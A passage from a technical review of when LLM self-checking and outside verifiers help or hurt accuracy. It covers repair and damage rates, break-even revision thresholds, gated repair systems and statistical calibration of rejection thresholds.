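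The generator's strength mainly affected the detection rate. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared errors only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so harder questions don't explain the pattern.

In the examples examined, the strong generators' wrong solutions were internally consistent. An early mistake, such as a missed case, carried through to the end without causing a contradiction. The weak generators' wrong solutions contained contradictions, which a verifier can detect without having the right answer. To find an error in a consistent solution, the verifier has to recheck the step where the solution went wrong, and it may make the same mistake there.

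This makes revision riskier for a strong generator, beyond the effect of its high starting accuracy. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time, and the verifier catches 17% of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. Among 1,000 answers, the verifier rejects 17 wrong ones and 18 correct ones. If it caught 68% of the errors, it would reject 68 wrong answers and still only 18 correct ones.

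Filtering also helps weak generators more than strong ones. On moderately easy math problems, keeping only the answers that GPT-4o accepted cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

#### When does a stronger verifier help?

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but the pattern depended on how hard the problems were. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard knowledge and reasoning questions it hardly rose.

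On some hard reasoning questions, verifiers did worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It would reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones, so using it as a filter would leave only wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on medium problems with a weak or medium generator, and small on very easy or very hard problems or when the generator was the strong Qwen2.5-72B. On reasoning questions, both verifiers caught fewer than half of Qwen2.5-72B's errors. The smaller verifier caught more of them, but GPT-4o still did slightly better overall because it rejected fewer correct answers.

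GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current verifiers may have higher limits. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger, but the drop was smaller.

### Are a strong model's errors deeper?

Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem or reasoning badly, while weak models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix on a second look. Li tested DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but 22% of DeepSeek's.

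These labels are weak evidence because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's shares (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from all 30 of its errors, although they would fit four, three and two errors out of nine. Its low repair rate is based on five repairs in 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of the two weaker models.

Li's results from repeated attempts are more convincing. In up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 61%, but DeepSeek fixed only 20%. This gap is too large to be chance, so DeepSeek's errors do seem harder to fix.

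DeepSeek's errors were not necessarily of a deeper kind. It failed on a different and probably harder set of problems, and a few of its 30 apparent errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which checking would not fix. Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the same problems better supports the idea that strong models' errors are harder to detect. It is less clear whether they are also harder to repair once detected.

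### When the generator has already checked its work

Many newer models check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained the least from a separate self-check.

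Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier checks left few mistakes for the separate check to find. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in its working. It catches 90% of the 70 that are easy for it to recognise and 10% of the other 30, so its own checks remove 66. A second check with the same abilities catches only about 9 of the remaining 34, because most of them are the kind it misses. It can still reject correct answers, so it may do as much harm even though it catches fewer mistakes.

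The phrase counts don't prove this explanation. A model can write "wait" without really checking its work, and the two families that use such phrases most are also the stronger solvers, which have less room to improve.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label each step in four open reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. About 85% to 95% of the steps that rechecked an earlier result confirmed it and changed nothing. Some of those results may still have been wrong, because a recheck that misses an error also counts as confirming the result.

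Most rechecks changed nothing, but when Long and colleagues interrupted every one they detected, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested. Solutions became 11% to 13% shorter. Skipping only rechecks similar to past ones that had rarely found errors made solutions about 8% to 9% shorter and changed average accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

The share of useful rechecks may also depend on the problems. About 30% of rechecks had corrected something in a separate collection of about 10,000, which Long and colleagues used to decide which rechecks to skip.

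Further checking can still help models that reason well. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a structured verification procedure raised the average scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 above those of a single attempt. Scores rose more from following the procedure's revision plan than from just selecting an answer, but revision cost about three times as much. Some of the gain from selection may come from having several attempts to choose from.

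### What is known about newer models

The largest model Lu and colleagues tested has 72 billion parameters, and the strongest Zhou and colleagues tested is GPT-4o. There seems to be no similar comparison of self-checking with outside checking for the frontier models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence concerns somewhat older models or different kinds of judgement.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 and Claude as reviewers of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40% of the errors per review. Claude found 27% in a fresh session, but a larger share of its reports matched planted errors. On a score that combines both measures, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

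In one comparison, one review by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may not come from using different models. Song has no original output to check any of Claude's reviews against, so all these comparisons with Claude are uncertain.

Testing with planted errors may also hide the main weakness of self-checking. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be very good at catching random errors and still miss those its generator tends to make, so a test should use the generator's own mistakes.

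An outside verifier can add false rejections of its own. Song's keyword search found 136 false alarms, about 7% of the outside reviewers' total, in which another model claimed that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist. A verifier trained on older data could easily make this mistake about a feature or tool released after its training.

Choosing a verifier from another company doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. On one benchmark, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 42% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 4%.

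Frontier models from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The error correlation between frontier models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. That alone doesn't make a small model a good verifier, since it can also make far more errors.

Models' errors overlap less on other tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked work against written criteria. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was the strictest on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

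*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives separate error counts for several newer models. The models checked AI agents' work against a list of criteria, using a method called Sauron or another called Gandalf.

| Model and method | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gandalf | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sauron | 38 | 40 | $415 |
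| GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron | 33 | 63 | $64 |
| Claude Opus 5, Sauron | 60 | 39 | $270 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron | 63 | 68 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Sauron | 48 | 96 | $149 |

The method mattered about as much as the model. Switching from Gandalf to Sauron cut GPT-5.6 Sol's errors from 121 to 65. GPT-5.6 Luna with Sauron made 131 errors, only 10 more than Sol with Gandalf, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

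Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra made almost the same number of errors, 99 and 96, but Terra rejected far more work that met the criteria. Opus 5 could be the safer choice if most of the work is correct and each rejection triggers a risky revision. Terra costs less and would suit a system in which a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary revision.

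## Which answers should be sent back for revision?

A system doesn't have to revise every answer or none. If it can estimate the chance that a particular answer is wrong, written $q$, it can apply the break-even rule to that answer alone. Revising the answer has a $qr$ chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one and a $(1-q)d$ chance of doing the reverse, so revision raises expected accuracy when

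$$q > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Here $r$ and $d$ are the repair and damage rates the system would have if it revised every answer. The threshold is one minus the break-even accuracy. With a 30% repair rate and a 5% damage rate, the threshold is about 14%.

If a generator is right 95% of the time, revising all of its answers to 1,000 questions at those rates repairs 15 and breaks about 47. If a gate instead selects 50 answers, of which 20 are wrong, revising only those repairs six and breaks one or two. Accuracy then rises, even though most of the revised answers were already right.

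Doctors face the same choice when they decide whom to treat. Under the rule in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, they treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $L/(L+P)$, where $L$ is the loss from treating a healthy person and $P$ is the benefit of treating a sick one.

### Adding the costs

Breaking a correct answer may cost more than repairing a wrong one gains. Let $\lambda$ be the number of repairs that would make up for one broken answer. Let $k$ be the cost of computing one revision, as a share of the value of one repair. If a repair is worth a dollar and a revision costs two cents, $k$ is 0.02. The rule becomes

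$$q > \frac{\lambda d + k}{r + \lambda d}.$$

With the same repair and damage rates as before, the threshold changes as follows:

| Repairs to make up for one broken answer ($\lambda$) | Cost of a revision ($k$) | Revise if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.30 | never revise |

In the last row, even an answer that is certainly wrong has only a 30% chance of repair, which is just enough to justify the computing. Zhang proposes a similar formula with a weight for harm and a penalty for computing, but tests only the case where harm and repair count equally and computing carries no penalty.

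The compute for the check that produces $q$ doesn't belong in this threshold, because the system has already used it. It does matter when deciding whether to have a verifier at all, and it can be large. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) writes an average of 44,761 tokens (word fragments) per problem, enough for more than eight further attempts by the solver. On GPQA, the results didn't establish that the verifier was better than using those tokens for more attempts and a vote, or that the two were equally good.

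### A likely error may not be a likely repair

The rule so far uses the same $r$ and $d$ for every answer, but some errors are much easier to repair than others. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being wrong. One comes from an attempt that ran out of space, and if it is wrong, revision would repair it half the time. The other depends on a fact the model never learned, and if it is wrong, revision would repair it only 2% of the time. If revision breaks 5% of right answers in both cases, it raises the first answer's chance of being right by 28 percentage points and lowers the second's by 0.8.

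A gate therefore needs to estimate the chance that revision will change this answer from wrong to right and the chance that revision will change it from right to wrong. It should revise when the first is greater than $\lambda$ times the second plus $k$. A perfect error detector would prevent all damage, but it could still send back many answers that the generator can't fix. As Zhang points out, a gate that can't predict the result of a revision is as likely to block a helpful change as a harmful one.

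*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies LLM critics that interrupt an agent partway through a task and derives the same threshold for the agent's failure rate. The results depended less on how accurately the critic predicted failure than on how the agent responded to the interruption. Even in favourable settings, an ideal critic produced gains of only about 1 to 3 points in the paper's analysis.

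Extra work may improve few answers even when many are wrong. *RASER* (2026) describes a gate for a system that answers questions by looking up documents. After one quick search, the gate determines whether to run a procedure that takes more computation. One such procedure improved the answers to 9–16% of questions. The gate sent 14% of questions to it, and it helped about three times as often on questions with high gate scores as on those with low ones.

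### Calibrated repair of financial answers

In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a complete system, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), around the break-even rule. CAR handles questions about company reports, where an answer can quote a real figure but attach it to the wrong year or company. They divide each answer into requirements, the separate facts it must state correctly, and apply the rule to these instead of to whole answers. So $q$ is the share of requirements that a draft misses, $r$ is the share of missed requirements that repair recovers, and $d$ is the share of satisfied requirements that repair loses.

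They first calibrate the system on questions with known requirements. The model drafts an answer to each question and then repairs every draft, while Claude Sonnet 5 judges which requirements each version meets. This gives $r$ and $d$, and further trials show which checks fix which kinds of error. A new draft then goes through up to four steps:

1. The *probe* reads the question, evidence and draft without changing anything. It answers yes or no to whether there is a concrete reason to suspect each of five kinds of error: an omission, a value attached to the wrong thing, an unsupported claim, a faulty calculation or a misinterpretation.
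2. The *gate* combines those five answers with simple features of the text to estimate the share of requirements that the draft misses. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system returns the draft unchanged.
3. The *targeted check* looks for the errors that were common on the 50 most similar calibration questions. The system also points the model to a relevant passage in the evidence or a suspect part of the draft.
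4. The *limited edit* lets the model either add up to 80 tokens or replace at most two pieces of text covering no more than 20% of the draft. If the system finds no valid edit, the draft stands.

Two of their examples show why the check and the edit need limits. In one, a draft gives a company's 2023 sales as its 2024 sales. A generic verifier accepts the number because it appears in the income statement, but checking which year it belongs to reveals the error. In the other, capital spending rises from $1,142 million to $1,284 million, and the draft correctly calls this a 12.4% increase. The generic verifier divides by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changes the answer to 11.1%.

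#### The threshold on FinQA

On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, Guo and colleagues repaired every calibration draft. This recovered 6.8% of the missed requirements but lost 8.1% of the satisfied ones. Repair should therefore gain more than it loses only when a draft misses more than 8.1/(6.8 + 8.1), or 54%, of its requirements, so the system should leave a draft alone even if it probably misses half of them.

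If a draft misses 30% of its requirements, repair changes the expected share satisfied by 0.30 × 6.8 − 0.70 × 8.1, a loss of 3.6 points. If it misses 70%, the same calculation gives a gain of 2.3 points. The gate sent 44% of FinQA drafts to repair. On the other two question sets, FinRank and Fin-RATE, repair recovered more than it lost, and the thresholds were 40% and 44%.

#### Comparison with generic verification

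The table gives average results for three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on all three question sets. Chain-of-Verification writes questions about the draft and answers them separately before revising. RARR compares each claim with the evidence and makes the smallest edit that fixes a mismatch. The break-even column is calculated from the two rates before it.

| Method | Missed requirements recovered | Satisfied requirements lost | Break-even share satisfied | Extra tokens per question |
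|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generic check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 55% | 3,417 |
| Three generic checks and a vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 64% | 10,467 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 71% | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 85% | 8,240 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 87% | 5,343 |

CAR corrected almost twice as many wrong answers as one generic check and made less than a third as many correct answers wrong, at about one and a half times the cost. On FinQA, the generic check lowered the accuracy of all three models by about half a point or less, while CAR raised it by 2.8 to 3.7 points. The small rates in the table are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the answers, agreed with human judgements in only 91.8% of 400 test cases. But it judged every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual rates.

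RARR comes close to CAR without a gate, which suggests that small, well-aimed edits matter more than choosing which drafts to repair. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing one part of CAR at a time:

| Version | FinRank, Qwen3-14B | FinQA, Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised drafts | 31.1% | 70.2% |
| Full CAR | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Same checks for every question | 31.9% | 72.1% |
| No gate | 30.4% | 70.5% |
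| No pointer to the relevant text | 28.9% | 70.3% |
| No limit on edits | 27.4% | 69.0% |

Removing the limit on edits did the most harm. Even with the gate in place, unlimited rewriting made both models' answers less accurate than their unrevised drafts. Removing the pointer did the next most harm, followed by removing the gate. Choosing different checks for different questions mattered least. The FinRank differences are only 5 to 11 answers out of 135, but the order was the same on FinQA, which has 1,147 questions.

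The gate was useful even though its estimates were not very accurate and had a correlation of only 0.51 with the true share of missed requirements. In the drafts the gate sent to repair, CAR recovered 20.3% of missed requirements and lost 5.3% of satisfied ones. Together with the overall rates, these figures suggest that the gate sent back about 72% of all missed requirements and 40% of all satisfied ones.

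The thresholds may also have been too high. CAR recovered 14.6% of missed requirements on the test questions, where it skipped some drafts, compared with an average of about 11% when it repaired every calibration draft. Skipping drafts can't make the same repair step recover more. The test questions may have been easier to repair, but if calibration underestimated how much the final repair step would recover, the gate left alone some drafts it should have sent back.

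### Check the answer or allow a longer first attempt?

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a gate to predict directly whether revision would repair an answer. Their system, SEVRA, uses Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the first attempt. If the gate sends an answer back, the same model must carry out at least two checks, such as substituting the answer into the problem or solving the problem another way. It keeps the answer if the checks pass and tries to repair it if they don't. To train the gate, they ran this procedure on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and recorded which wrong answers it repaired.

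| Test and policy | Accuracy | Answers verified | Right answers broken, share of all | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, first attempt only | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| MATH-500, always verify | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH-500, selective | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH-500, longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K, first attempt only | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 1,180 |
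| GSM8K, always verify | 93.4% | 100% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K, selective | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K, longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 1,157 |
| CommonsenseQA, first attempt only | 76.5% | 0% | 0% | 2,234 |
| CommonsenseQA, always verify | 72.3% | 100% | 5.9% | 4,794 |

On MATH-500, selective verification made fewer correct answers wrong than verifying every answer did. Its accuracy was also 0.8 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. On GSM8K, verifying every answer corrected as many answers as it made wrong, while selective verification kept the benefit by sending back only 3% of answers.

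Verifying every answer lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 76.5% to 72.3%. The published totals imply that verification repaired 7.5% of wrong answers and broke 7.8% of right ones, so sending an answer back helps on average only if its chance of being wrong is above a threshold of about 51%. On MATH-500, the same prompt repaired about 46% of wrong answers and broke 3.7% of right ones, which puts the threshold below 8%. A gate that was tuned on mathematics and estimated only the chance of error would therefore send back far too many everyday-knowledge answers.

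Dip and colleagues give no result for their gate on CommonsenseQA, but it could not have helped much there. Even a perfect choice of which answers to verify would have raised accuracy only to 78.3%. Taking the most common of five separate answers reached 78.4%, but used about five times as many tokens as one attempt.

#### What the mathematics gate detected

Much of the gate's success came from detecting first attempts that had hit the token limit. On MATH-500, 45% of attempts hit the limit, and only 12% of those gave the right answer. Verification raised their accuracy to 49%. The attempts that finished were already 98% accurate, and verifying all of them lowered their accuracy slightly.

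The pattern was even clearer on GSM8K, where only 38 of 1,319 attempts ran out of space. Verification increased the number of correct answers among those 38 from 6 to 20, which was the whole gain from selective verification. Always verifying added the same 14 correct answers but cancelled that gain by reducing accuracy on the completed attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%.

Based on these figures, a rule that verified all the attempts that ran out of space and no others would have scored about 75.7% on MATH-500. A gate using simple features, such as the number of tokens and whether the attempt finished, scored 75.9%. The best gate, a 1.7-billion-parameter LLM, scored 76.3%. Someone building such a system could start with the simple rule and then test whether a trained gate improves accuracy enough to justify training and running it.

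#### Spending the tokens earlier

If the main problem is that the model runs out of tokens, the obvious remedy is to raise the limit. Allowing 8,192 tokens for the first attempt matched the accuracy of selective verification on both mathematics tests, while using 28% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 13% fewer on GSM8K.

Doubling the limit doesn't double token use, because many solutions finish well before they reach the limit. A higher limit also reduces the number of extra calls the system makes to extract an answer from an unfinished solution. On GSM8K, the system used slightly fewer tokens with the higher limit than with the lower one.

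Dip and colleagues recommend adjusting the first attempt's token limit before adding a gate. At 8,192 tokens, 23% of MATH-500 attempts still hit the limit, so raising it might have helped further. They didn't test selective verification after the longer attempt, which would show whether the gate still helps once most solutions finish. A higher limit won't help a system whose attempts already finish, such as one that makes confident mistakes in short answers.

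Instead of revising an answer, a system can use the same tokens to generate more attempts and take a majority vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons that involved a model inspecting its own work, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Even at 7 billion parameters, methods that always rewrote the answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. Much stronger models may be better at reviewing their own work, so these results may not apply to them.

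Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method that asks the model whether its answer is correct and tries again only if the model judges it incorrect. The smallest model approved its own answer to every question, so Reflexion never revised anything. This made the method look efficient, and a system's owner would miss the reason without counting how often answers are sent back for revision.

### Choosing which steps of a coding agent to check

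A coding agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) checks individual steps before the agent takes them. A small verifier model with 4 billion parameters scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the verifier scores three candidates, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The verifier's mistakes do harm by replacing a good next step with a worse one, since it doesn't reject finished code or write a critique for the agent to follow.

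On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the best version raised the MiniMax-M2.7 agent's resolution rate from 75.5% to 77.2%. It compared alternatives at only 3.4% of steps and added 9% to the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 72.6% to 74.3%. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.5 to 1.4 points.

Zou and colleagues then varied how often the verifier intervened, using 202 tasks whose outcomes differed more between runs. With a version of the verifier trained to give only a score, 72.3% of tasks were resolved when the verifier compared alternatives at 0.47% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step.

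Most of that fall just cancels an earlier gain. The agent resolved 68.5% (±3.5 points) of these tasks without any verifier, so checking every step may have been no worse than checking none. The 72.3% may also overstate the improvement, because it is the best result from five settings. At about 58 steps per task, making comparisons at 0.47% of steps means roughly one comparison for every four tasks. About 55 comparisons would then have to account for about eight extra resolved tasks, which seems a lot.

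Still, comparing more often could plausibly give worse results. Zou and colleagues trained the verifier on clearly different actions from weak and strong models and removed near-duplicates. In use, all the candidates come from one agent and may differ only slightly. The verifier may therefore be good at spotting a poor action but bad at choosing between several reasonable ones. If most proposed actions are already good, replacing them often can improve results only slightly and creates many chances to make them worse.

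On the full set of issues, MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 75.3% when it judged its own candidates at every step, almost the same share as without checks, but at 3.35 times the cost.

The larger loss came from telling the agent about the verifier. In one set-up, the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should make them diverse. The share of issues resolved fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. These are single runs, but the losses amount to about 26 and 31 issues. The agent's behavior changed most around the point where it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. Inventing alternatives for the verifier may have interrupted that work, regardless of how good the verdicts were.

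The best steps to check may be near the end. In another set of single runs, comparing alternatives only when the agent was finishing its work covered 4% of steps and resolved 76.6% of issues. Comparing them at every fifth step covered 21% and resolved 75.0%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but one issue in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows how a late step can undo good work. All four runs that Zou and colleagues examined produced a fix that passed the agent's own tests. In two of them, the agent then left out a regenerated file that the fix needed, and the submitted patch failed.

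## How can a rejection threshold be set from data?

The break-even rule depends on the repair rate and the damage rate, which both vary with the model, the prompt and the questions. Anyone who runs a verifier should therefore measure these rates on their own workload rather than rely on figures from someone else's system.

### A calibration run

The measurement takes six steps:

1. Collect a random sample of the questions the system really receives, with the generator's answers.
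2. Have the verifier score every answer. If it gives only yes-or-no verdicts, run it several times and use the share of rejections as the score, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) do in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.
3. Revise every answer, even those the verifier likes, with the prompt and critique that the finished system would use.
4. Label each answer right or wrong before and after revision, without looking at the scores.
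5. Group the answers into bands by score and count the repairs and the damage in each band.
6. Choose the bands where revision gains enough to be worth its cost, and test that choice on fresh answers.

Here are invented results for 1,000 answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time. A high score means the verifier rates the answer as probably wrong.

| Score band | Answers | Wrong at first | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
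|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 14 | 3 | 14 | −11 |
| Middle | 200 | 30 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| High | 100 | 56 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 29 | +3 |

Revising everything gains three correct answers, while revising only the high band gains 15. In the high band, revision repairs 20 answers and breaks five, a difference that is unlikely to be chance ($p$ = 0.004). In the middle band, revision is about as likely to break an answer as to repair one, and it also takes compute, so the threshold should go between the middle and high bands.

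The gain of 15 is probably too high, because this threshold was chosen for looking best on these same answers. If revising the high band in another 1,000 answers repairs 17 and breaks 6, the better estimate of the gain is 11. Anyone who adjusts the threshold again after seeing that result needs a third sample to test it.

Labelling usually takes the most work, but when answers are short, working out the net change only requires labels for the answers that revision changed, because revision can't repair or break an answer it leaves unchanged. If revision changed 90 answers here (the 61 repaired or broken, and 29 where one wrong answer replaced another), labelling those 90 before and after revision would be enough to fill in the whole last column.

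In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) show how much changing only the threshold can improve rejection. They tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On simple sums, Jev picked the right number 99% of the time when it was listed, but picked "none" only 7% of the time when every number was wrong. Jev tended to give "none" a higher probability when the right number was missing than when it was listed, but usually not the highest of the four options. Using 20 development problems, they set a new rule to pick "none" whenever its probability reached 3%. On 100 fresh problems, this raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the right number was listed fell only from 99% to 97%.

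They chose that threshold for an even mix of lists with and without a right answer, a mix that may not match real use. On purchase totals, the same method gained 55 correct rejections per 100 lists without a right answer and lost 8 correct choices per 100 lists with one. It would therefore lower accuracy if more than about 87% of lists contained a right answer.

### How many labelled answers are enough?

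The repair rate can be estimated only from wrong answers, and a strong generator produces few of them. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a sample of 200 answers contains about ten wrong ones. If revision repairs three of those ten, the measured repair rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The last column below shows what this uncertainty does to the threshold, assuming that the damage rate is exactly 5%.

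| Labelled answers | Wrong at first | Repaired | 95% interval for repair rate | Revise if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% | 7% to 43% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 18% to 45% | 10% to 22% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | 12% to 17% |

200 labels are too few to determine whether the right rule is to revise almost any slightly doubtful answer or only answers that are about as likely to be wrong as right. Reaching the same precision for a generator that is right 99% of the time would take five times as many labels.

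If there are too few wrong answers, one way to find more is to label more of the answers with high scores, since most of the errors are there. In the invented example, the high band has a tenth of the answers and more than half of the errors. Someone could label all of that band and a random seventh of the low band, then count each labelled low-band answer seven times. This is better than adding wrong answers from an older, weaker model, because those errors tend to be easier to detect and may be easier to repair.

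### Capping the false rejection rate

A strong generator produces few wrong answers but many correct ones, so it is easier to set the threshold from correct answers alone. One can choose the highest acceptable false rejection rate, say 5%, and set the threshold so that the verifier rejects no more than that share of correct answers.

The obvious way to cap false rejections at 5% is to score 100 correct answers and set the threshold so that exactly five fall above it, but the true false rejection rate would then exceed 5% about 62% of the time. The threshold is too low if the sample happens to contain unusually few suspicious-looking answers. In a simulation with larger samples, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found that about half of the thresholds set this way led to error rates above the cap. Their paper, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics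 (NP-ROC)*, gives a rule that leaves a safety margin.

The rule sorts the scores of $n$ correct answers from lowest to highest, sets the threshold at the $k$-th score, and rejects only answers that score above it. For a cap $\tau$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of breaking it, $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\tau)^j\,\tau^{\,n-j} \le \delta.$$

The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 5% of all correct answers exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ sampled scores fall below the ideal one. Each score has a 95% chance of falling below it, and the sum is the probability that $k$ or more do.

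Nie and colleagues applied the rule to mathematical proofs, using 100 valid solutions to Putnam competition problems, a cap of 5% and at most a 10% risk of exceeding it. The sum is 11.8% for $k = 98$, which is above the 10% limit, and 3.7% for $k = 99$, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 100 scores.

One test compared two verifiers, both running on gpt-oss-120b, on 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to other Putnam problems. The first verifier judges the whole solution 16 times and counts the votes to reject. The second, OSVerify, proposes specific errors and votes 16 times on each.

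| Cap | Verifier | Rejects a solution with | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Whole-solution votes | (never rejects) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 16 votes | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Whole-solution votes | 15 or 16 votes | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 15 or 16 votes | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Whole-solution voting became useless at the 5% cap because at least two of the 100 valid calibration solutions had received all 16 votes to reject, which put the threshold at the maximum score. Changing the threshold can't fix a verifier that unanimously rejects too many correct answers. When Nie and colleagues instead picked the threshold on the test solutions, the same voting method appeared to catch 38% of invalid solutions within the 5% limit. Setting the threshold without fresh data can therefore make a verifier look much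 more useful than it is.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers are independent and come from the same source as the correct answers the system will receive. That may not hold when checking a model's proofs, because the 50 valid test solutions were official ones. Models wrote the 58 invalid ones, so the verifier may partly have been distinguishing writing styles. Fifty solutions are also too few to confirm the cap, since two rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rejection rate of almost 14%.

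The rule needs at least 45 correct answers for a 5% cap at this level of risk, and 230 for a 1% cap. (Tong and colleagues' text gives 29 for the first case because it swaps two of its examples.)

Capping false rejections doesn't guarantee that revising the rejected answers will improve accuracy. If its rates at the 5% cap held for a generator that is right 95% of the time, OSVerify would reject about 38 correct and 39 wrong answers in every 1,000.

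#### Capping errors among accepted answers

Someone who uses the verifier as a filter may prefer to cap the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested this on grade-school mathematics with seven open models and found that small samples are rarely enough to certify such a cap. To certify a 10% cap with 90% confidence, the 22 most trusted calibration answers must all be right. If the method tries 20 possible thresholds, as Balaji's does, the top 51 must all be right. Certification is harder with a more accurate generator, because a useful cap must be below the generator's already low error rate.

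When the data are insufficient, the method accepts nothing, which counts as a success under the guarantee. In one simulation, it issued a threshold in only 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those thresholds broke the cap, but the method still met its guarantee of failing at most 10% of the time. The excesses were mostly small, typically 4% to 12% of the cap. A guarantee of this kind means little unless the reader also knows how often the method issues a threshold.

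### Asking a stronger checker about doubtful answers

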